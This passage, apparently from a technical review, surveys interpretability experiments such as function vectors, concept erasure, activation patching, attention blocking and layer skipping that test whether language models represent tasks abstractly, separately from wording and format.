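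Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned this into a standard measurement in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They replaced the human inspector with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored the result as

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − accuracy before)

where the ideal classifier has learnt from unbiased data. If the biased classifier gets 60 percent right on the balanced set, the ideal one 95 and the edited one 81, the score is 21/35, or 0.6. Deleting features improved biased classifiers in both models they tested, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The original method used autoencoders at many places in the network, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a single one can do well if it is of a newer type. The results also changed little when they left out the judge and simply deleted the features most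 useful for predicting gender. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81.

Later work suggests that the method's results depend more on the quality of the features than on the exact procedure. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with a faster way of choosing features in three language models. The faster method reached similar accuracy on profession with fewer features, and its output matched the person's gender about 50 percent of the time, as it should if gender plays no role. Muhamed and colleagues kept the procedure but trained the autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percent on whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, had the lowest accuracy. The general autoencoders had evidently missed some of the gender information the classifier used.

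SHIFT shows that a model can represent a task-relevant property and an irrelevant one separably, even when the classifier's training data confounds them. It is limited evidence for the abstraction hypothesis, though, because gender is part of a biography's content and not a surface feature like its language or layout. The classifier was also added by the researchers. In the version with a single autoencoder, it reads the edited state directly, with no later layers of the language model in between, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself would still work without the deleted features.

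Retraining the classifier after a deletion can undo some of the benefit. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, which reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited states raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, but widened the gap again to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those states better than by guessing.

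## Isolating the task component and moving it between prompts

If a model stores the task "give the opposite" separately from a prompt's wording, a researcher should be able to copy that part of the hidden state into a differently worded prompt and get antonyms. Deleting that part should stop the model from giving antonyms, however the prompt is worded.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Two groups published copying experiments in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which ask for a colour. Their method has three steps:

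1. Replace the query with a dummy (Plum for Corn), so that the hidden state can't contain anything about the real query.
2. Run the model up to a chosen layer and save the hidden state at the last arrow. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector at the same layer.

The examples can now affect the answer only through the saved vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they reached with the examples in the prompt, compared with only 10 to 20 percent without the vector. The best layer was an intermediate one in every model.

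Hendel and colleagues also inserted task vectors into prompts that contained examples of a different task, and the model mostly followed the vector instead of the examples. When the examples showed the next letter (a → b) and the vector came from a capitalisation task (a → A), the model capitalised 77 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 78 and 95 percent of the time.

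Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed a task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's effect is

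P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

averaged over many prompts and tasks. Researchers call this kind of copying between runs activation patching. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, ten of them in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the stack. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks, counting only queries that the model gets right when it sees ten examples.

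| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also worked in other prompts, though less well. In 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, they raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6 to 40 percent. In ordinary sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually", the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 0 to 61 percent. It produced antonyms in 53 percent of cases even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

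Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect. The vector evidently specifies the task, and the layers above it still have to compute the answer.

So one vector from the middle of the network can be enough to set the task. These experiments don't establish whether that vector is abstract, because they moved vectors from one kind of open-ended prompt to another, and a vector may carry a lot besides the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it should retain whatever the examples have in common, including their language and layout.

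### Where in the prompt the vector forms

Hendel's group took its vectors from the token just before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at other positions, using three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They marked each question in their prompts with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They saved the hidden state at each mark and at the line break between them, then inserted each state at the same place in a prompt without examples.

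For most tasks, only the state at the last colon restored the task, and states at the other positions gave accuracies near zero. But from any of these positions, linear probes could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, even among tasks that share a vocabulary. So the task can be decoded over most of the prompt, but a state that can set the task in another prompt forms mainly where the model is about to answer.

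The comparison is somewhat biased against the earlier positions, since a state inserted there can affect the answer only if later attention heads retrieve it. The separation is also incomplete, because the state from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when the researchers moved it to the last colon.

Vectors from prompts with more examples worked better for 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as counting how many of three words are colours. Their vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples, so a single vector may not be enough for a task that requires keeping count.

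Li and colleagues found the best layers in the middle, as the earlier groups had. But when a prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, a vector from the last colon supported mainly the first task, and the vector for the next task formed at the comma before its answer. The antonym vector also differed slightly when antonyms were the first part of a longer task, although it led to the same answers. So a prompt evidently doesn't have one fixed task component that a researcher could delete once and for all.

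### Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

In their February 2026 paper *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues directly tested whether function vectors survive a change of format. They used seven concepts: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

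The researchers selected attention heads in two ways. The first was activation patching, as in the original work on function vectors but averaged over all three formats. The second compared the heads' outputs directly, without using the model's answers. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, then took the rank correlation between these similarities and a table containing 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. A head scores well if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across formats and differ from its outputs for plural prompts. The concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

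The two methods identified mostly different heads. Their top 20 heads shared none in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both kinds of head lie in similar layers. The separation is slightly less clear further down the ranking. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-100 sets shared six heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two.

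Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from prompts with the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the concept. The multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate cluster when the answer was a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer can't fully explain the separation. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, and their similarity within a question type was 0.55.

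This rules out invariance for function vectors, but not additivity. Suppose that antonym contributes (1, 0, 0) and synonym (−1, 0, 0), while the open format contributes (0, 5, 0) and multiple choice (0, 0, 5). The two antonym vectors are then (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), with a cosine similarity of 0.04, while antonym and synonym in the same format have a similarity of 0.92. These figures resemble the published ones, even though the task part is identical in both formats. The similarity across formats is low because the format part is so large. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear concept should show up as cosine similarity across formats, but in this example it doesn't. The parallelism score would settle whether the vectors are additive, because it compares differences between concepts, which removes the format part.

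A further patching experiment suggests that different prompt formats share some task information. Using Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23 for a single head, and outputs from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. When the researchers inserted outputs into multiple-choice prompts instead, no head had an effect above 0.02. The top five heads always included some of the function-vector heads and never a concept-vector head.

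### Steering with both kinds of vector

To test how the vectors affect answers, the researchers used prompts with examples of two tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, the model usually continues with the translation. The researchers added an antonym vector at the last token and measured how the probabilities changed. For the query "salty", before the vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49 percent probability to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

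| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open | sweet, +56 | sweet, +49 |
| French, open | su (as in *sucré*), +31 | sweet, +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | sweet, +35 |

A function vector keeps the format of the prompts it was extracted from. Vectors from French prompts push the model towards French antonyms, and vectors from multiple-choice prompts push it towards the bracket that comes before the answer letter. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations about as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so part of what these vectors encode seems to be a general signal for a foreign language.

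The concept vector produces much the same answer whichever of the three sources it comes from. When the prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation, a concept vector from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym. The vector apparently supplies "antonym" while the prompt determines the language, as the abstraction hypothesis predicts.

Averaged over concepts, though, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but can't start one. The researchers got the best results by multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15. An effect at that strength shows how later layers can respond to a direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much those layers rely on it in normal operation.

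An additive function vector would also produce a bracket, since adding the whole vector adds its format part too. One could first subtract the average multiple-choice vector and check whether "sweet" then becomes more likely.

### Being abstract and driving the answer

Concept vectors and function vectors come from different heads, so finding both does not show that an abstract vector controls the task. Researchers who looked only for a shared encoding would find the concept vectors and could report that the model represents tasks abstractly. If they tested only for causal effect, they would instead find the function vectors and could report that one compact vector controls the task.

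In earlier experiments by Opiełka and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 70B sometimes formed the right concept vector, an abstract encoding of the relation, but still answered incorrectly. The model may have encoded the relation without having learned the particular word, so these errors don't prove that later layers ignore the concept vector.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the split. Concept-vector heads might detect the task and pass it on to function-vector heads, which carry it out, or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that normally has little influence. The first explanation would preserve much of the abstraction hypothesis, because an abstract stage would feed a format-specific one. The two sets of heads are at similar depths, which fits a parallel backup somewhat better but doesn't rule out the first explanation.

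Patching can't settle this either, because it replaces one head at a time, and if several heads carry the same information, replacing any one may change little. Ablating the concept-vector heads together would test more directly whether the model depends on them. The selection method looked for heads that encode all seven concepts, so it could also have missed abstract heads that serve only one.

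### Rules that apply to any words

Function-vector heads can be abstract in another way. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made from random tokens, followed by the first two items of a third. The pattern was either ABA or ABB. After "cup fox cup" and "oil map oil", for example, "sun pen" should continue with "sun". The model got 95 percent right.

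Three groups of attention heads appear to work in sequence. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark whether the third word of each example repeats the first word (A) or the second (B). In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the word that A or B stands for.

A patching experiment supports this. It uses an ABA prompt ending in "sun pen" and an ABB prompt ending in "pen sun". The right answer to both is "sun", which repeats the first item in the ABA prompt and the second item in the ABB prompt. If a head's output encodes the word "sun", copying it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt shouldn't change the answer. If it encodes "repeat the second item", the answer should move towards "pen". Copying the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads moved the answer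 towards "pen".

As the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had that effect only when almost no heads were left. This control usefully holds depth constant, but random heads from those layers would have made a stricter comparison than the lowest-scoring ones.

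The abstraction isn't perfect, because the outputs of both kinds of symbolic head still contained some information about the particular words. But the scores of the symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for function-vector heads on the same prompts, so the two are largely the same heads. This overlap is compatible with the split that Opiełka's group found, because Yang and colleagues changed the words and kept the layout, while Opiełka's group changed the layout. A head can respond to a rule regardless of the words used and still respond differently when the rule appears as a multiple-choice question.

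### Heads that name the task

Comparing instructions with examples is a harder test, because prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" have little in common except the task. Guy Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that function vectors from instructions and function vectors from examples depend on mostly different attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that the two kinds of prompt share.

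They applied the logit lens to the output of each head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some heads' outputs decoded to words for the task itself, and the researchers call these heads lexical task heads. With both Japan prompts, head 25 in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns", and with a prompt about the maker of a car it gave "companies". An antonym prompt produced "opposite" and words for the same idea in Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical heads were shared between instructions and examples.

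To test whether the shared heads do the same job, they averaged the heads' outputs over prompts for a task, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the query ("Japan:"). Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't restore the target task, even though the two tasks shared some heads. The method recovered about 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

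The strength of these heads also helps explain why wording matters so much. Accuracy on one set of antonyms differed by a factor of four between prompts, and the prompts that led to right answers activated more lexical heads, and more strongly. In 14 of 17 tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised both accuracy and the number or strength of these heads, as expected if they encoded something like a posterior belief about the task. Scaling the heads up fixed some of the failed prompts. A model can hold the same task representation for two wordings and still do worse on one because the signal is weaker, so a drop in accuracy after a change of wording is poor evidence against a shared representation.

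The criteria for a lexical head are generous. A head qualifies if at least one of its top ten words describes the task in at least 10 percent of the prompts of a given style. The researchers chose the list of descriptive words, though they got comparable heads with lists written by other language models. The 73 percent figure also comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly.

The logit lens also limits the search, since a task representation needn't resemble a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares logit-lens results with the effects of function vectors. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, the function vector for giving a word's first letter steered every test case correctly, but the logit-lens score for that task was 0.08. For reversing the sentiment of a text, the logit-lens score was 1.00, but steering succeeded in 36 percent of cases. Lexical heads are good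 evidence that instructions and examples share one mechanism, but its effects vary widely, so there may be other mechanisms that they don't share.

### A filter trained on the answers

Instead of copying the task part, a researcher can try to delete everything else. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, did this with a filter on the hidden state at the last token. If h is the state, the filter replaces it with

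h′ = h · W₁ · W₂

where W₁ compresses the state to r numbers and W₂ expands these to the original size (leaving out a constant term). They trained both matrices on 2,048 prompts without examples, together with the right answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. After the filter, they also stopped the last token from attending to earlier ones, so that the deleted information couldn't return from the prompt.

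The main test was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Without examples, Llama 3.2 1B got 4.5 percent right, because it usually continued with a word that was neither label. A filter that kept at most 0.7 percent of the dimensions raised accuracy to about the 87 percent reached with eight examples. Keeping only two of the 2,048 dimensions still improved accuracy greatly.

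The researchers deleted more than 99 percent of the dimensions and the task became easier, but this supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because the answers used in training determined what the filter kept. W₁ could learn to detect the sentiment, as a probe does, and W₂ could learn to write "positive" or "negative". The filter would then supply the task, and needn't uncover one that the model had already chosen. Cho and colleagues themselves propose that a state without examples contains information for many possible tasks. If so, a filter trained on different answers should extract a different task from the same sentences.

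The low starting point also exaggerates the gain. An instruction that named the two labels raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 4.5 to 49 percent without the filter. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 48 percent without any instruction. Much of the small Llama model's low starting accuracy therefore came from missing information about which words to answer with.

The experiment shows that a few linear directions contain enough information about sentiment to answer the question, and that the later layers can produce the label without the rest of the state or the prompt. For this one type of task, then, a large part of the state can be deleted without harm. The experiment doesn't separate surface features from other information, because the filter discards both.

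The method failed at naming a country's capital, where no filter of any width did better than the unfiltered model. The researchers' explanation is that a sentiment label discards most of the input, while capitals map one-to-one to countries, so the answer depends on exactly which country the prompt names. A filter worked for matching people to their professions, where many names share an answer. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a wide enough filter could pass the state through unchanged. The blocked attention may be responsible, since later heads often retrieve facts from the position of the country's name.

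Ordinary prompts with examples provide better evidence, because the model was not trained to use the filter's directions on them. Cho and colleagues measured how much of the variation among hidden states passes through the filter. In the middle and later layers, this share rose with the number of examples, and accuracy rose at roughly the same rate. Instructions had almost no effect on the share, even when they improved accuracy considerably. Examples and instructions therefore seem to affect the hidden state differently, even though they share lexical heads.

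### Ablating the denoising heads

The researchers then looked for the attention heads behind this shift and named them denoising heads. They removed one head at a time and selected those whose removal most reduced the share passing through the filter. The table shows what happened to accuracy, in percent, when they set all the selected heads to zero. In the last three columns, the correct label doesn't appear in any of the eight examples, so the model can't copy it from them.

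| Model | Intact | Denoising heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Label absent: intact | Label absent: denoising heads zeroed | Label absent: random heads zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3 13B Instruct | 76.9 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
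| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 77.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

(The figures are averages over six classification tasks, except for the 13B model, which the researchers tested only on film reviews.)

With ordinary examples, the loss is modest in every model but the smallest, and in Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct it isn't statistically distinguishable from the effect of random heads. When the label is absent, the heads matter much more, though accuracy falls nearly to zero only in the smallest model. The researchers searched only some layers in the larger models, so they may have missed important heads.

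Two things weaken the link with abstraction. The selection depends on a filter that training had aligned with the right answers, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. Also, a head can't directly delete anything from the residual stream. One head the researchers examined attends to sentiment words in the query, which suggests that it adds information about sentiment until other information matters less. Losing that head would hurt the model whether or not it stores the task in abstract form.

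### Deleting task features from a middle layer

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleted smaller pieces. They used sparse autoencoders, as SHIFT does, each with about 65,000 features from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of its 26 layers.

The researchers tested four tasks in which the prompt supplies a rule or pattern. In Word Content, for example, each prompt gives a made-up rule, such as "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". A list of words that includes both follows, and the correct answer is "find". The researchers built 50,000 prompts per task from 1,000 sets of rules or examples, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. They counted a feature as part of the task if it was active at the last token in at least 90 percent of the prompts, with a similar requirement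 within nearly all of the 1,000 sets. They then set all of a task's features to zero at that token. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and repeated this 20 times.

The table gives accuracy in percent with one type of autoencoder, known as TopK. Accuracy before the deletion is 100 percent by construction.

| Task | Features deleted | Task features deleted | Matched random features deleted |
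| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Applying a made-up rule about fictional categories | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Removing nine features from one middle layer ruins performance on Word Content, and the matched control shows that deleting just any active features doesn't cause the same damage. This control is better than the random directions used in many erasure experiments. The size of the effect still depends on the type of autoencoder. With an older type, deleting 25 features left accuracy on Word Content at 76.5 percent.

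The vocabulary changed from prompt to prompt, so the selected features can't depend on particular words. But the layout of each task stayed the same, and a feature that responds to the layout would pass the selection as easily as one that represents the rule. Four of the five features for copying are also among the nine for Word Content, so they may support something general, such as retrieving an answer from earlier in the prompt, rather than either task specifically. Hoang and colleagues similarly regard the shared features as a possible common core of in-context learning.

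The effects of individual features fit that interpretation. When the researchers deleted one of these features in many prompts, the changes in next-token scores rarely followed a common direction. A feature that helps the model copy a word would behave this way, because the word is different each time. To establish that the nine features carry the task "Word Content" in particular, one would have to show that deleting them still destroys performance when the same rules appear in a new layout, but leaves the model able to do unrelated tasks.

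## Cutting later layers off from the input text

Deleting a few features from a middle layer still lets later attention heads read the rest of the prompt. A coarser experiment stops every layer above a chosen depth from attending to the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the model still answers correctly, the information the upper layers needed from the prompt had already reached the remaining positions.

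To block attention, a researcher changes the scores that an attention head gives to other positions. The head turns its scores s into weights

weight on position j = exp(sⱼ + mⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ + mᵢ)

where m is 0 for visible positions and −∞ for blocked ones. Blocked positions get a weight of zero, and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first position changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

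### When a model stops needing the examples

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh investigated where a model recognises a task. Their prompts contained five translations between English and French, labelled only "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer the task from the examples. They blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer through the last, and measured translation quality as they moved the starting layer higher.

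When blocking started at a low layer, translation quality was close to zero. As the starting layer moved later, quality rose steeply within a few layers and levelled off well before the end, at roughly layers 13 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B and 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. In the two older models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the number of examples hardly affected where quality levelled off. Blocking the sentence to translate still lowered quality when it started at much later layers, often until a few layers before the end. The models therefore finished using the examples earlier than the query, which fits the idea that a task representation forms in the middle layers.

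But the models still wrote French after the cut, so information about the target language must have passed from the examples to other tokens along with the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the upper layers represent "translate" and "French" separately or as a single English-to-French task. It also doesn't show that the task is stored in one place. The query tokens attend to the examples in the lower layers, so each may carry some of the task information, and every new token of the translation attends to the examples again in those layers.

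### Overwriting the earlier tokens

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) left attention switched on but changed the hidden states of earlier tokens in four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. One experiment replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer with noise, either random vectors of the same length or the original numbers in shuffled order. Another, called freezing, stopped updating the earlier tokens at the chosen layer, so all later layers used their hidden states from that layer. The table gives the approximate layer, out of 32, from which each change did no harm.

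| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | 15 | 20–25 |
| One-digit sums | Llemma | 16 | 29 |
| Questions about a passage | Llama 2 | 18–20 | 25–27 |
| Questions about a passage | Yi | 25 | never |
| Questions about a passage | Mistral | 30 | never |

Freezing leaves the surface features in place, because the frozen states still contain the words, so it shows only that the earlier tokens need no further processing. Noise removes the words, and the models tolerated it only from much later layers, or not at all. When the task was to answer a question about a passage with a phrase from it, two of the three models kept using the passage into the last layers.

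The researchers also replaced the hidden states of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those of "France" from a second prompt. When they did this below a certain layer, the models answered "Paris". When they did it in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome". The upper layers no longer needed the hidden states of "Italy", but only because "Italy", or already "Rome", had reached the last position. This shows that the model had moved the information, which isn't evidence that it had made the information abstract.

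Skipping attention in the upper layers usually had about the same effect as shuffling. The exception was arithmetic, where accuracy fell to chance no matter which layer the skipping started from. Missing information about earlier tokens can't fully explain this drop, since adding noise in the last 10 percent of layers didn't reduce accuracy on the same sums. Skipping attention also removes what each head adds from the current token, which may have caused the drop.

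### The same cut in newer models

Engineers have since used these findings to save computation, and their work tests the findings on larger models and more varied tasks. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that the last 8 of its 32 layers could not see the prompt, apart from the marker at the start of the text. The model averaged 51.2 over 11 benchmarks, against 51.4 for a model with the same training and full access. When those layers could not see the start marker either, the average was 49.1.

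The start marker gives the upper layers no information about the prompt, because in this type of model a token attends only to the tokens before it, and the marker has none. Yet restoring access to it recovered 2.1 of the 2.3 points lost. Most of the damage from the cut therefore came from disturbing the attention heads, which often put spare weight on the first token, and very little came from the missing text. In any blocking experiment, a drop in accuracy need not mean that the model needed the blocked information.

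Cutting off more layers affected some tasks more than others. When only 16 layers had access to the prompt, the code score barely changed but the maths score fell sharply. The ability to follow instructions declined steadily as more layers were cut off. These results also may not apply to ordinary models, because a model trained with the prompt hidden from its upper layers may learn to collect information earlier.

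The basic test in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a form of freezing that needs no training. It used five models with 30 to 320 billion parameters, which combine attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. The deep layers had to build their memory of the prompt from hidden states taken 63 to 89 percent of the way up the model. This changed the next-token probabilities by less than 0.1 nats per token, where 0 means no change. Predicting the next token directly from the same depth was off by 6.8 to 11.1 nats. The deep layers are therefore essential for choosing the next token but do little to store earlier ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) and *POP* (2026) report the same contrast.

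The main risk Ma and colleagues identify is in copying identifiers exactly from the prompt. Copying them requires the precise characters, so a small average change in the probabilities can hide a loss of the surface detail the task depends on.

### Merging tokens into words

Pooling tests whether later layers need a word's separate tokens. If a tokeniser splits "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al", the researcher merges the three hidden states into one at a chosen layer and passes the shorter sequence to the later layers. If the model has already formed a single representation of the word by then, merging should have little effect on its performance.

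Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) ran this test in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers averaged the states within each word, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the averaging.

| Model | 1% depth | 25% depth | 75% depth | 100% depth |
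| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The researchers conclude that models keep a token-level focus well into the middle layers. Their results with other ways of merging tokens support this conclusion. When they kept only the last token of each word, Llama 3 8B lost 95 points with merging at a quarter of the depth and 60 points at three quarters. The small losses from merging at the very top are less informative, because hardly any layers remain to process the merged tokens.

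They also report that larger models are more sensitive, but the evidence is mixed. At a quarter of the depth, Qwen 3B lost 13.6 points and Qwen 1.5B lost 10.0, averaged over the ways of merging, but the 3B version of Llama 3 was more sensitive than the 8B version.

Merging random groups of tokens did more harm than merging words, so the grouping matters. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 3B, accuracy at a quarter of the depth was 69 percent with merged words and 39 percent with random groups. But when the researchers repeated each merged vector to restore the original length of the sequence, accuracy fell to 3 percent. The repeated vectors contain the same information as the merged ones, so lost information can't explain this fall, and some of the loss from merging probably comes from feeding later layers unfamiliar input. The experiment is better at showing that whole-word representations are not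 in place early on than at measuring how much token detail the middle layers need.

### Skipping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) left the prompt unchanged and deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that deleting any layer except the first barely worsened predictions.

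Skipping a layer removes only what that layer would have added. The input's language and exact words stay in the residual stream, so this robustness does not by itself support the abstraction hypothesis. Suppose that ten layers each add 1 to the score of the right answer and the model needs at least 5. Deleting one layer leaves 9, which is enough whether the layers work from an abstract task or from a memorised list of French word pairs. Lad and colleagues similarly attribute the robustness to redundancy, with many shallow paths through the network contributing to the same prediction. Later layers may also partly compensate for a missing one.

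Even the redundancy is less general than an average over ordinary text suggests. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers one at a time and measured accuracy on separate tasks. They score a layer's relevance as

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance)

so a layer scores 0 if removing it changes nothing and 1 if removing it reduces the model to guessing. In OLMo, a 32-layer model, removing layer 14 cost about 41 percent on a set of maths problems and 1 percent on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 16 lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average over ten datasets. In Mistral, removing layer 23 improved the maths score by about 25 percent and lowered the coding score by 6.

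A layer can make a small change to the residual stream that later layers amplify, and Hinostroza and colleagues prove that such a change can determine every answer. The size of an edit to the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on it, and this is also true of edits that erase a feature. Many earlier studies had judged a layer unimportant if its output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input. OLMo's layer 16 looks dispensable by that measure.

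### Taking away an image

Later layers can be cut off from an image more cleanly than from text, because a researcher can hide the image and leave the question in place. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, did this with models that read an image as a series of tokens placed among the words. In some runs they only blocked attention from text to image, and in others they also stopped the image tokens from being updated in the same layers.

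Across six sets of questions, the three main models kept more than 90 percent of the benefit they normally got from the image when it was hidden from their first six layers. Hiding it from about half the layers removed the benefit entirely. Hiding it from five layers at a time hurt performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA 7B, layer 12 in InternVL2 8B and layer 16 in OneVision 4B, and had almost no effect at either end of the stack. But performance collapsed when the text skipped just a few early layers, presumably because those layers assemble tokens into words.

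By the last layers, then, the models no longer need the image. The researchers examined the state at the last token as the models classified pictures by choosing one of ten lettered options. The letter for each class changed from one question to the next. In the middle layers, up to 90 percent of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, whatever its letter. In the later layers this fell below 40 percent, and the states grouped by letter, a feature of the answer format. The states were therefore most abstract in the middle layers, although the models depended least on the image in the last layers.

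### A name that still decides the answer

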